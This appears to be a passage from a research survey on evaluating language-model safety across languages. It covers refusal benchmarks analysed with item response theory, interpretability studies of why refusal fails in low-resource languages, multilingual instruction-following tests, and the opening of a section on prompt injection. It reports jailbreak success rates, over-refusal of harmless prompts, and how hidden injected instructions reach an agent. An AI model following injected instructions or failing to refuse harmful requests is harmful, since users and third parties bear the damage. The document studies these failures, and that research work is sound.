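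Some of the disagreement comes from using different tests. An eigenvalue ratio measures how much one trait dominates, while held-out log-loss shows whether adding traits improves predictions. One trait can dominate even when adding others improves predictions. The ratio calculated from the correlations between HarmBench's three traits, with each trait weighted equally, is about 3.9, so HarmBench might also have passed the cutoff of 3. MultiJail's ratio is still higher, for at least three possible reasons.

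The most obvious difference is the type of prompt. MultiJail's prompts are mostly short, direct questions on harmful subjects, with no category for copyrighted text and no separate test of truthfulness or excessive refusal. XSafety covers a wider range of behavior, including attempts to override a model's instructions, and has a lower ratio. Both results would make sense if a model's responses to direct harmful requests largely reflect one trait and its responses to other kinds of prompt also reflect others.

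The choice of models may also matter. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations of only 16 models, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 134 models from several dozen developers, so their models had more room to differ in more than one way. Eight of the 61 configurations were the non-reasoning versions of Grok, which were unusually unsafe. Prompts that these versions answered and other models refused would correlate with one another for that reason alone, and this could produce a strong first factor.

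A third possibility is saturation, where nearly every model passes nearly every prompt. Stewart and colleagues set aside three other datasets on the HELM leaderboard because models passed 92 to 94 percent of the prompts, leaving too little variation to analyze. MultiJail is close to that level, with safe-response rates between 87 and 98 percent depending on the subject. Ten responses per prompt give finer measurements than a single pass or fail, but a second trait is still hard to detect when failures are rare.

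Zhang and colleagues checked for this problem by removing the main trait's effect and looking for leftover correlations between prompts. The average leftover correlation was 0.027 for prompts on the same subject and 0.004 for prompts on different subjects, both far below the usual limit of 0.2. This is good evidence against large separate traits for each subject, but weaker evidence against a trait that affects only a few prompts, since an average over many pairs could hide it.

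### What the number of traits means for comparing representations

If one trait is enough to describe refusal, an evaluator can report one refusal score for each language, match models on their total scores, and use anchor items from any subject. Treating refusal as one trait is probably a reasonable approximation for a set of direct harmful requests like MultiJail.

If refusal is several traits, each needs its own score and anchors, because a change of representation may weaken one without affecting another. Matching within each category of prompt then reduces false flags, but it can hide a failure that affects the whole category, so the evaluator should also report how much each category's average changed. It would also help to compare these flags with those from matching across all prompts, because a prompt that a detector flags both ways is more likely to have a problem of its own, such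 as a mistranslation.

Refusals of harmful and harmless requests should stay separate in either case. If an encoding made a model refuse everything, its HarmBench score would rise and its OR-Bench-Hard score would fall, so their average might not change. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that averaging scores that point in opposite directions also makes the average harder to estimate. When they combined unadjusted scores from HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, 25 prompts reproduced the ranking of models with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation was 0.96 after they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that all three benchmarks measured strictness.

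The number of traits can also differ between representations, which would violate configural invariance. One trait might be enough to explain the results of a refusal test in English, while two are needed in Javanese because models vary more in how well they understand the prompts. Zhang and colleagues report a single eigenvalue ratio for the whole of MultiJail, so their result doesn't show whether one trait is enough in each language.

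### Short adaptive tests

Once researchers have estimated each prompt's difficulty and discrimination, they can test new models with far fewer prompts. An adaptive test estimates the model's θ after each response, then chooses the prompt that is most informative at that level. In the two-parameter formula, the information from a prompt is

I = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the probability of a safe response. A prompt with a = 2 that the model refuses half the time has an information value of 1. One with a = 1 that it refuses 95 percent of the time has a value of about 0.05, so the evaluator would need 21 such prompts to learn as much.

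A small fraction of a benchmark's prompts can be enough to approximate models' rankings or scores. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) used six adaptively chosen prompts out of 5,694 in AIR-Bench 2024 to rank models left out of the fitting. The correlation with the full ranking was 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random prompts. On three other benchmarks, adaptive tests reached a correlation of 0.90 with 80 to 95 percent fewer prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with about ten prompts, 97 to 99 percent fewer than in the full benchmarks.

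The advantage over random selection is less consistent. Spagliardi and colleagues found that 17 random HarmBench prompts ranked the models as well as 17 chosen ones. On SafetyBench, random selection reached the 0.90 mark with about 556 prompts, while the adaptive test had not reached it with 3,000. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that with 50 prompts, random selection estimated scores at least as well on five of their eight benchmarks.

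Spagliardi and colleagues used only English prompts, and a short test that works in English may not work in Swahili. In a long test, shifts in individual prompts partly cancel out. Suppose the shifts in Swahili vary around the overall shift with a standard deviation of 1 logit, and all prompts are equally informative. The average shift over 300 prompts would typically be off by about 0.06 logits. Over ten prompts, it would typically be off by about 0.32 logits, more than half of the overall shift of 0.5 in the earlier Swahili example.

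Adaptive tests favor prompts with high discrimination, which is risky because discrimination seems to carry over poorly between languages and is hard to estimate even in English. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half, the 25 AdvBench prompts with the highest estimated discrimination in one half kept only 28 percent of it in the other. A statistical correction raised this to 68 percent. An adaptive test may also give the same model different prompts in English and Swahili, so errors in the prompts' estimated difficulties could be mistaken for an effect of language.

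A fixed short test avoids that last problem because every model gets the same prompts in both languages. Spagliardi and colleagues report savings of 80 to 99.8 percent with fixed sets, though the prompts still need checking for DIF. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that each new setting, including each low-resource language, would need its own calibration. For Swahili, an evaluator has to run the full set on many models before shortening it, which takes far more work than testing one model in full. The short test therefore saves work only if the evaluator reuses it on many later models.

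## What changes inside the model when refusal fails in a low-resource language

A model that helps with a harmful request in Swahili may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm but not acted on it. The reply looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. In the first case, the model has to learn to recognize harm in Swahili, while in the second it only needs a stronger link between what it detects and what it does. Researchers have tried to tell the two cases apart by inspecting models' internal activity.

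### How a harmfulness score works

A language model processes a prompt in a series of steps called layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. The individual numbers rarely mean anything, but prompts that have something in common tend to produce similar lists.

To build a harmfulness score, researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and average the activations for each set at one layer. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives a direction, and a prompt's score is its position along that direction:

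v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / |μ_harmful − μ_harmless|

s(x) = h(x) · v

The two μ terms are the averages, the bars give the length of the difference, and h(x) is the list of activations for prompt x. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 3) for harmful prompts and (2, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with activations (4, 2) scores 4.0, between the harmless average of 0.4 and the harmful average of 5.4.

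*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that changing activations along a single direction could suppress refusals of harmful requests or cause refusals of harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* later distinguished two directions. Pushing activations along one led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing along the other tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgment of harm. A model could therefore represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it.

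### Lower scores in low-resource languages

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. They extended PolyRefuse, a set of machine-translated prompts, to include 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts per language. GPT-4o mini judged whether each reply was a refusal. The table gives refusal rates for harmful prompts, then harmless ones.

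| Model | High-resource (%) | Medium-resource (%) | Low-resource (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 / 0.9 | 74.4 / 2.5 | 28.8 / 13.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 / 1.7 | 92.5 / 1.6 | 70.3 / 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 / 0.6 | 69.8 / 1.1 | 32.5 / 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 / 1.1 | 78.9 / 1.7 | 43.9 / 9.8 |

The low-resource averages combine very different cases. In Swahili, Gemma refused 86.2 percent of harmful prompts and 1.0 percent of harmless ones. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4 percent of harmful prompts and 5.4 percent of harmless ones, so it was no more likely to refuse a prompt that was harmful. The judge was instructed to count garbled and irrelevant replies as non-refusals, so some of Qwen's non-refusals may reflect a failure to read Amharic.

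Aziz and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and applied it unchanged to the others. They measured how well it separated harmful from harmless prompts by AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, and well above the chance level of 0.5 even in the worst low-resource cases. Some languages had a high AUC and a low refusal rate in the same model, so many of the failures can't be explained by a complete absence of information about harm.

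Harmful prompts scored lower on average in low-resource languages, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models usually refuse. When the researchers artificially strengthened the harm signal, refusals in these languages rose, but the models needed a larger boost than in high-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models usually detect the harm, but too weakly to trigger a refusal.

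### A shifted score or a weaker one

Two changes could lower the scores of harmful prompts. In this invented example, a model refuses every prompt that scores above 4, and the scores of harmful and harmless prompts each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Condition | Average score, harmful | Average score, harmless | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
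| English | 6 | 2 | 91 | 9 | 0.97 |
| Swahili, all scores lower by 2 | 4 | 0 | 50 | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| Swahili, only harmful scores lower by 2 | 4 | 2 | 50 | 9 | 0.83 |

The model refuses half the harmful prompts in both Swahili conditions. Lowering the threshold from 4 to 2 restores the English results exactly if all scores have shifted, but no threshold can restore them if only the harmful scores have fallen. In that second case, a threshold of 3, for instance, would refuse 75 percent of harmful prompts and 25 percent of harmless ones.

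The levels of measurement invariance offer an analogy. If the score is the response and the trait is 0 for a harmless prompt and 1 for a harmful one, the intercept is the average harmless score and the loading is the gap between the two averages. If all scores fall by 2, the intercept drops from 2 to 0 and the loading stays at 4, so the score still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, but its zero point has moved. If the harmful scores alone fall by 2, the loading drops from 4 to 2. This is only an analogy because the trait belongs to the prompt, not the model, and the researchers know its value in advance.

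Aziz and colleagues' best evidence for a shift is that choosing a new threshold for each low-resource language often improved the classification of new prompts, even with only one or two harmful examples and as many harmless ones. With so few examples, keeping the high-resource direction and moving the threshold usually worked better than computing a new direction.

Their other results suggest that a shift isn't the whole explanation. Suppose a language has an AUC of 0.85, and the scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width. With the threshold set to weight both kinds of error equally, the model would refuse about 77 percent of harmful prompts and 23 percent of harmless ones. Recalibration alone could not bring the model up to its English performance in that language.

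Refusals of harmless prompts rose from about 1 percent in high-resource languages to 9.8 percent in low-resource ones, although a downward shift should reduce these refusals too. Judge errors may explain part of the increase. People checked 600 low-resource replies and found that 473 were not refusals. The judge had labeled 32 of those 473 (7 percent) as refusals.

The choice of prompts is a more serious problem. PolyRefuse's harmful prompts come from collections of dangerous requests, and its harmless ones come from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The two groups differ in subject as well as harm, so a score could separate them partly because some are about weapons and others about cooking. A high AUC on these prompts may overstate how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

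Aziz and colleagues also tried to repair the models. They trained a classifier to flag harmful prompts from the models' activations, then strengthened the harm signal in flagged prompts and weakened it in the rest. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, the refusal rate for harmful prompts in low-resource languages rose from 43.9 to 67.2 percent, and the rate for harmless ones rose from about 10 to 12.7 percent.

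The causes of the remaining failures differed by model. In Gemma, the classifier had missed the harm in 94 percent of them. In Qwen, it had flagged the prompt in 68 percent, but the model still didn't refuse after the signal was strengthened. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two causes. So a better classifier could fix most of Gemma's failures but only about a third of Qwen's. Some of Qwen's failures may just be garbled replies.

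### The rival account

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), who created the original PolyRefuse in 14 languages, reached a different conclusion in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They found that a direction computed from English prompts affected refusal in all the other languages, and that directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. In *Safety Kernel*, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that about 0.1 percent of the internal units they examined were associated with safety in all six languages they compared. Disabling these units raised unsafe-response rates by 45 to 53 percentage points, while disabling as many random units made little difference. Giving the units the activity typical of English and Chinese refusals made the models safer in other languages. Both studies suggest that models have one refusal mechanism for all languages, so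 the failures probably come from the signals that mechanism receives.

Wang and colleagues attribute refusal failures to weak separation between the model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares how close each prompt's activations are to those of its own group and to those of the other group. A score near 1 means the groups form tight, well-separated clusters, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The table gives the share of harmful prompts each model complied with, then the silhouette score.

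| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% / 0.50 | 9.6% / 0.39 | 0.4% / 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% / 0.22 | 13.5% / 0.24 | 1.4% / 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% / 0.23 | 14.9% / 0.20 | 3.1% / 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% / 0.24 | 21.0% / 0.21 | 4.5% / 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% / 0.32 | 74.0% / 0.29 | 56.6% / 0.23 |

English has the highest silhouette score in all three models, as the account predicts, and Yoruba has the lowest in Gemma. But in Llama and Qwen, Yoruba scores higher than German, although Llama complied with 82.9 percent of the Yoruba prompts and only 3.5 percent of the German ones. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact cluster, which raises the score even though the cluster is poorly separated from the harmless prompts. If so, the silhouette score is a poor test of their account.

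They also found that the harmful prompts the model didn't refuse lay between the harmful and harmless clusters. This fits both accounts, because a downward shift would also move harmful prompts toward the harmless side.

The size of the gap that either account must explain depends on which judge classifies the responses. Wang and colleagues' figures imply that Gemma refused about 43 percent of the harmful Yoruba prompts. Aziz and colleagues, who used the same model and benchmark but a different judge, reported 67 percent.

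### The Minionese study

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) avoided mismatched subjects by pairing each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless version of similar length and structure, such as a letter encouraging peace in place of one inciting violence. They then translated the pairs into 17 other languages and tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B.

The researchers trained a probe in each language, which is a simple classifier trained to separate harmful from harmless prompts using the model's activations. A probe trained on Swahili can find information about harm even if the model stores it differently in Swahili than in English. The researchers sorted the languages into four tiers by amount of training data. The probes' AUC was at least 0.85 in the top three tiers, which include Swahili. It was lower in the bottom tier, and close to chance in the late layers for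 Yoruba and Zulu.

The results therefore support both explanations, in different languages. In Swahili, Qwen failed to refuse 96 percent of the harmful prompts even though a probe could detect the harm. In Yoruba and Zulu, the information about harm seems to degrade. Ifebi and colleagues classify most failures as a mixture of weak harm and refusal signals.

The Yoruba result appears to conflict with Aziz and colleagues, who found an AUC well above chance in every low-resource language, including in the same Llama and Qwen models. The matched prompts may explain this, since a probe can't separate them by subject. Aziz and colleagues also measured their scores in the middle layers, while the Minionese probes came close to chance only in the late ones. A model might encode the harm in a Yoruba prompt partway through and then lose that information before replying.

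Ifebi and colleagues also report that the activation patterns that mark harm in the lowest-resource tier are almost perpendicular to those in English. This seems to contradict the shared direction Wang and colleagues found, but noise could account for much of the difference. In thousands of dimensions, two noisy estimates of the same direction can end up far apart, and even the high-resource languages were 40 to 65 degrees from English.

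Neither study shows that the models understood every prompt they failed to refuse. Minionese removed replies that were very short or in the wrong language, then counted every remaining reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. A fluent but irrelevant answer would therefore count as a success. Llama's 100 percent attack success rate in Yoruba may include many replies to prompts it misunderstood.

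### What would decide between the accounts

A fair comparison of the two accounts would use matched prompts and the same models, languages and layers. Researchers would measure the average harmless score and the gap between harmful and harmless scores in each language, and see which predicts refusal. If the shift matters most, models should often fail to refuse harmful prompts in languages where all scores are low, even if the AUC is as high as in English. If separation matters most, refusal should fall with the AUC, and moving the threshold should help little.

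Researchers could also compare the individual harmful Swahili prompts that a model answers with those it refuses. If the answered prompts have lower scores, the failure probably lies in the harm signal. If the scores are the same, something later in the process has gone wrong. Researchers should separately analyze prompts that fail a comprehension check.

A training experiment gives some evidence that models represent harm in Swahili prompts without using that information in their replies. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5 7B safety training in only English, Chinese and Korean. Before training, the model gave unsafe answers to 56 percent of MultiJail's Swahili prompts. After training with each of six standard methods, the rate was still between 44 and 57 percent. The researchers then trained a small classifier to detect harm from a middle layer, using the same three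 languages, and trained the model to use the classifier's output when replying. The Swahili rate fell to 13 percent. The classifier had no Swahili examples, so the middle layer must already have represented much of the harm in a form common to these languages, and the standard methods had made little use of it.

Evidence from activations is easy to misread. In their study of look-alike letters, Zhang and colleagues tried to use a probe to explain why refusals no longer matched how harmful the requests were, but later withdrew the result.

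### Whether the results apply to larger models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models, and most of the studies use the same two, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Agreement between the studies is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they had tested different models.

Yang and colleagues provide some evidence on the effect of model size. They tested Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters, and their classifier recognized harm in Swahili more accurately in models that scored higher on a Swahili general knowledge test, with smaller gains among the best models. If this pattern continues, larger models should miss harm less often, and a larger share of their remaining failures would come from recognizing harm but not acting on it. The researchers also report similar patterns in Qwen3 models and in other languages. But both families come from the same developer,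 and a curve with three adjustable parameters can fit a few points closely even if general ability isn't the cause.

Model families also differ in what triggers refusal. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that refusal in OLMo 3 7B depended mainly on a narrow harm signal, while in Llama it drew on broader moral content. In GPT-OSS 20B, which reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning could change the decision to refuse in either direction. Many leading models now reason this way, and a score computed at the end of the prompt would miss a decision that changes during the reasoning.

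In TukaBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 was far less safe than the larger Claude Opus 4.8 on prompts translated into African languages. Opus may recognize harm better in these languages, or it may act on that recognition more reliably, and the models' behavior alone can't show which. Anthropic could check by comparing the two models' activations. Outside researchers don't have access to those activations, so they would have to run the comparison on large open-weight models instead.

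## Instruction following and ability tests in many languages

A model that refuses harmful requests in English but not in Yoruba may simply do badly at most things in Yoruba. To find out, an evaluator can give it harmless instructions in both languages and count how many it follows in each. Instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword, work best because they don't require a judge model that reads Yoruba.

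Most of these tests are based on IFEval, an English test from 2023 with 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction. For example, a model might be told to write a story that uses the word "sneaker" at least ten times and contains no commas. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of replies that follow every instruction in the prompt. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual instructions followed, so it is usually higher. Both have a strict version and a loose version that allows minor formatting differences.

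### Accuracy by language and model

In *Marco-Bench-MIF*, Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) extended IFEval to 30 languages and tested more than 20 models, most of them from 2024. The table gives the average of strict and loose accuracy at both the prompt and instruction levels.

| Model | English (%) | German (%) | Bengali (%) | Swahili (%) | Yoruba (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.3 | 84.4 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 62.3 |
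| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 84.2 | 79.7 | 79.3 | 59.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5 | 82.3 | 79.0 | 73.3 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.7 | 63.6 | 56.9 | 32.9 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.4 | 51.0 | 39.7 | 32.0 | 16.3 |
| Average of all models | 76.2 | 70.7 | 56.3 | 49.7 | 29.2 |

Llama 3.3 matches Claude in English but scores 25 points lower in Yoruba, so English scores are a poor guide to the gap between them in other languages. Zeng and colleagues write that even Claude scores only 50 to 60 percent in low-resource languages such as Yoruba, Nepali and Kazakh. In their own results, Claude scores 62.3 percent in Yoruba, which is close to that range, but 80.2 in Nepali and 75.6 in Kazakh.

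*IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in 14 Indic languages, with about 800 examples in each. Some of the examples are translated from IFEval, and 321 of these are correct in every language. The next table gives loose prompt-level accuracy on those 321.

| Model | English (%) | Hindi (%) | Telugu (%) | Sanskrit (%) | Average of 14 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
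| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 88.5 | 80.4 | 88.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2 | 85.0 | 76.0 | 64.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.6 | 79.4 | 72.3 | 67.3 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 | 53.6 | 33.0 | 32.4 | 38.2 |

GPT-5's failure rate more than doubled, from 5.0 to 11.1 percent, even though its average drop was only 6 points, compared with 43 for Llama 3.1 8B. In logits, GPT-5's drop is 0.86 and Llama's is 1.97.

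The models were much better at avoiding a forbidden keyword than at including a required one. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that suppressing an idea is easier for models than producing an exact word. A simpler explanation is that a reply can avoid a forbidden word by accident. A model that misunderstood the whole prompt would usually pass, just as a nonsense reply can be counted as a refusal in a cipher test.

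A third test, *MAXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), helps to separate how well a model reads a language from how well it writes it. The researchers gave five commercial models 795 prompts in each of 23 languages, using programs to check most types of instruction and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge the rest. GPT-4o scored 84.9 percent in high-resource languages and 71.2 percent in low-resource ones, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 68.2 and 31.5 percent. They then gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the instructions in English and asked it to reply in the original language. Its low-resource score rose to 52.7 percent, while its high-resource score barely changed. If it did reply in the language requested, much of its difficulty with low-resource languages came from understanding the instructions rather than writing the answer.

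### Machine-translated and localized prompts

Zeng and colleagues made a machine-translated version and a localized version of the test in five languages. For the localized version, they changed names, places and customs to suit the culture. They report that testing with the machine-translated version underestimates accuracy by 7 to 22 percent, but the averages over their models show a much smaller effect.

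| Language | Whole prompts: localized (%) | Whole prompts: machine (%) | Single instructions: localized (%) | Single instructions: machine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 51.3 | 48.8 | 72.8 | 71.0 |
| Chinese | 55.2 | 53.6 | 76.3 | 74.9 |
| Malay | 56.3 | 57.4 | 67.1 | 68.1 |
| Spanish | 63.3 | 64.6 | 81.4 | 73.7 |
| Yoruba | 22.1 | 19.8 | 36.3 | 34.2 |

Most of the differences are under 3 points, and in Malay the machine-translated version scored higher. The one large difference, in Spanish, appears only when instructions are scored individually and reverses slightly when whole prompts are scored, so it may come from the scoring. Zeng and colleagues emphasize that Claude followed 7.1 points more of the localized prompts in Yoruba, but GPT-4o followed 5.1 points fewer. With 541 prompts in each version, a difference of 5 points could be due to chance.

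Jayakumar and colleagues went beyond localizing prompts and had a model write new ones based on Indic texts. These prompts differ between languages, so they can't be used to measure a gap with English. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64.1 percent on them, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's 62.6 percent, although Gemini was far ahead on the translated prompts. The new set covers only six types of instruction, all about keywords or length. Although its prompts are more natural, it seems to be poor at separating strong models from weak ones.

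### Instructions that carry over, need adapting or must be dropped

Some instructions cannot be the same item in two languages, however good the translation.

| Treatment | Instructions | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Reply in JSON; use three bullet points; give two answers | The same program can check the reply in any language |
| Adapt | Use or avoid a keyword; stay under a word limit; use no commas | The instruction makes sense, but the check or its difficulty changes |
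| Drop | Write in capital letters; use a Latin letter a set number of times | The script has no equivalent |

Chinese has no capital letters. A program that rejects replies containing lowercase letters would pass every Chinese reply, while a program that requires capitals would fail every one. Either way, every model would get the same result, so the item's discrimination would be zero.

Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, dropped instructions that depend on letter case, English word forms or the alphabet. Jayakumar and colleagues instead kept many of the capitalization prompts by adding an instruction to respond in English. This made the prompts possible to follow in Hindi, but harder than in English, because the model had to switch languages as well as capitalize correctly. The average gap between Hindi and English was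 28 points on these prompts, compared with 11 to 16 on other kinds. Some models replied in Hindi, and others switched to English but did not follow the capitalization instruction. The requirement to switch languages may therefore have created part of the gap.

Word counts are a problem in Chinese because writers don't put spaces between words. A program that splits text at spaces would count a whole sentence as one word, so nearly any reply would pass a maximum and fail a minimum. Better software can find the word boundaries, but the same word limit can still be harder to meet in one language than in another. One Telugu word often carries the meaning of several English words. A 300-word minimum therefore requires more content in Telugu and is harder to meet, while a 300-word maximum allows more content and is easier to meet. This is differential item functioning (DIF) in opposite directions,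 and the two effects could cancel out in the average score.

The program must look for the same keyword that the model was told to use, so Jayakumar and colleagues translated each keyword first, put it into the English prompt, and then translated the rest. One prompt required both "mom" and "mother", which became the same Hindi word, so in such cases they had to find a substitute. Inflection can also cause errors. If a keyword takes a different ending in the sentence, a program that looks for the exact form may mark a correct reply wrong, which may explain some of the low scores on required keywords.

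Punctuation and digits are easier to handle. Liu and colleagues wrote checks that recognize Bengali numerals and the wide commas used in Chinese and Japanese. But even a correct check can reject a reply that satisfies the intent of the instruction. When English prompts asked Gemma models to reply in another language, the models often added translations in parentheses for the reader, and the program counted those replies as failures.

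Dropping problem prompts makes the comparison between languages fairer but limits what it covers. Jayakumar and colleagues started with 541 prompts and kept 490 after editing. Native speakers approved between 440 and 490 of them in each language, but only 321 in all 14. The remaining prompts are the easiest to translate, so results on them may understate how much trouble models have with Indic languages in ordinary use.

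Translated tests also leave out rules that exist only in other languages, such as a ban on katakana, one of the Japanese scripts. *CAPITU* (2026) makes this criticism of Multi-IF, which translated IFEval's 25 instruction types into seven languages. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) reports that another test, M-IFEval, has special rules for French, Japanese and Spanish. Such rules are useful for comparing models within Japanese, but they have no English counterpart to use as a baseline.

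### How often ordinary questions shift

The instruction tests report averages, which can hide shifts in single items. Dhar and colleagues found significant differential item functioning (DIF) in a third to a half of translated exam questions. They used 250 mathematics problems and 400 general knowledge questions.

They first asked whether the same items were hard in every language. Kendall's W, their measure of agreement, is 1 if every language ranks the items identically and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. On the mathematics problems, it was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. Noise alone does not explain the low figure for discrimination. When the researchers split the models into two halves and refitted the formula in each, the two sets of discriminations had an average correlation of 0.61 within the same language, compared with 0.10 between languages.

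To choose anchor items for measuring DIF, Dhar and colleagues ranked the items by difficulty in each language and kept the quarter whose ranks varied least, which gave 63 anchors for mathematics. Ranks stay the same if every item becomes harder by the same amount, so this method, unlike Lord's chi-square, doesn't need the languages to be on a common scale beforehand. But it probably favors very easy and very hard items, which have fewer neighbors to swap ranks with. It could also fail when half the items shift in difficulty together, because the shifted and unshifted items would then change ranks by similar amounts.

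The researchers used these anchors to align the languages and then tested the remaining items against English, so the 48 percent DIF rate for mathematics excludes the anchors. If none of the anchors shifted, about 36 percent of all 250 problems had DIF. For general knowledge, the rate was 32 percent, but Swahili accounts for much of that. In Swahili, 69.1 percent of the questions showed DIF, compared with 21 to 27 percent in Spanish, French, German, Chinese and Japanese.

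Faults in the test probably cause some of these shifts. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined the same mathematics test after noticing that GPT-5 scored 97.6 percent in English and 80.0 percent in French. One cause was the program that extracted the answers. French replies may write two thousand as "2.000", which the program read as 2. Translation errors were another cause. For example, the German version of a question about how many girls were not in the Girl Scouts had lost the word "not". With corrected questions and a better program, GPT-5 scored 99.6 percent in English and 98.4 percent in French.

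Gemma 3 27B's score in Bengali rose even more, from 45.2 to 91.2 percent. Most of that gain came from changing the scoring program so that it could read Bengali digits. A human tester would have noticed the problem immediately, but the low score made it look as if the model couldn't do arithmetic in Bengali.

Faults like these can easily produce DIF because they affect only some items. The French number format, for example, matters only when the answer is large enough to need a separator or the model writes out decimals. Dhar and colleagues used the original translations, so their data include the translation errors, though they used different software to read the answers. Errors in the test don't explain all the differences between languages, since GPT-OSS 20B still scored 99.6 percent in English and 81.2 percent in Swahili after the corrections. Dhar and colleagues tested only small models,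 and the shifts may be rarer or smaller in leading models.

### Comparing refusal with ability in the same languages

These exam questions are all harmless, so shifts in performance on them cannot be safety failures. An evaluator therefore has to compare a drop in refusals in another language with the drop in ordinary performance in that language, just as with a change of format.

Published results allow a rough comparison for one model, Qwen2.5 7B. Wang and colleagues measured how often it complied with the harmful PolyRefuse prompts, and Zeng and colleagues tested it on harmless instructions. In the table, every reply that didn't comply counts as a refusal, and the drops from English are in logits.

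| Language | Refused (%) | Instructions followed (%) | Drop in refusal | Drop in instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90.4 | 73.7 | – | – |
| German | 86.5 | 63.6 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Chinese | 85.1 | 70.5 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Thai | 79.0 | 57.3 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Yoruba | 26.0 | 19.8 | 3.29 | 2.43 |

In German and Thai, refusal fell about as much as instruction following. In Chinese it fell 0.34 logits more, which could be chance. In Yoruba, instruction following fell by 2.43 logits. The same drop would have lowered refusal from 90 to about 45 percent, but refusal fell to 26 percent. The model's weak Yoruba could therefore account for more than half of the fall, and the rest looks specific to refusal.

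This split depends on the choice of baseline. Following an instruction in Yoruba is probably harder than refusing, because the model has to write passable Yoruba, so the comparison may overstate how much of the lost refusal comes from weak ability. A hard mathematics test would have the same problem. Unsafe answers are equally harmful whatever their cause, but the remedy may differ. A model that barely reads Yoruba may need training on more Yoruba text as well as more examples of refusal.

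The rate of DIF needs a baseline too. MultiJail and the mathematics test both include Bengali, Chinese, Swahili and Thai, so an evaluator could give both tests to the same models and apply the same detector. Dhar and colleagues found DIF in 63 percent of the mathematics problems they tested in Swahili, so if the detector flagged half of the harmful prompts in Swahili, that would not by itself be strong evidence of a safety failure. Stronger evidence would be larger shifts than in mathematics, or shifts that consistently made one subject, such as weapons, harder to refuse. The two tests would need similar numbers of responses per item, because a detector flags more items when it has more data.

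Moon and colleagues included a baseline in their test. They gave models a task with and without a second instruction that contradicted it, in the same language, and divided the score with the conflict by the score without it. Suppose a model scores 80 percent without the conflict and 60 percent with it in English, and 60 and 45 percent in Hindi. The ratio is 0.75 in both languages, so the conflict lowers the score by the same proportion in each. The 15-point gap between the two scores with the conflict reflects the model's weaker performance on the task in Hindi. The ratio becomes unreliable when the model can barely do the task, because the score without the conflict is then so low that a change in a few replies can shift the ratio substantially.

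## Resistance to prompt injection in other languages

A prompt injection works only if the model follows the attacker's instruction. A model that follows fewer instructions in Telugu than in English may therefore follow fewer injected instructions in Telugu, even if it is no better at distinguishing them from the user's. Injection is also harder to test than refusal because the input has several parts, and each can be in a different language.

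### Which part is in which language

An AI agent under a prompt injection attack receives the developer's system instructions, the user's task, outside material such as a web page, and an instruction hidden in that material. If each of these four parts can be in English or Swahili, there are 16 possible combinations, 14 of which mix the two languages.
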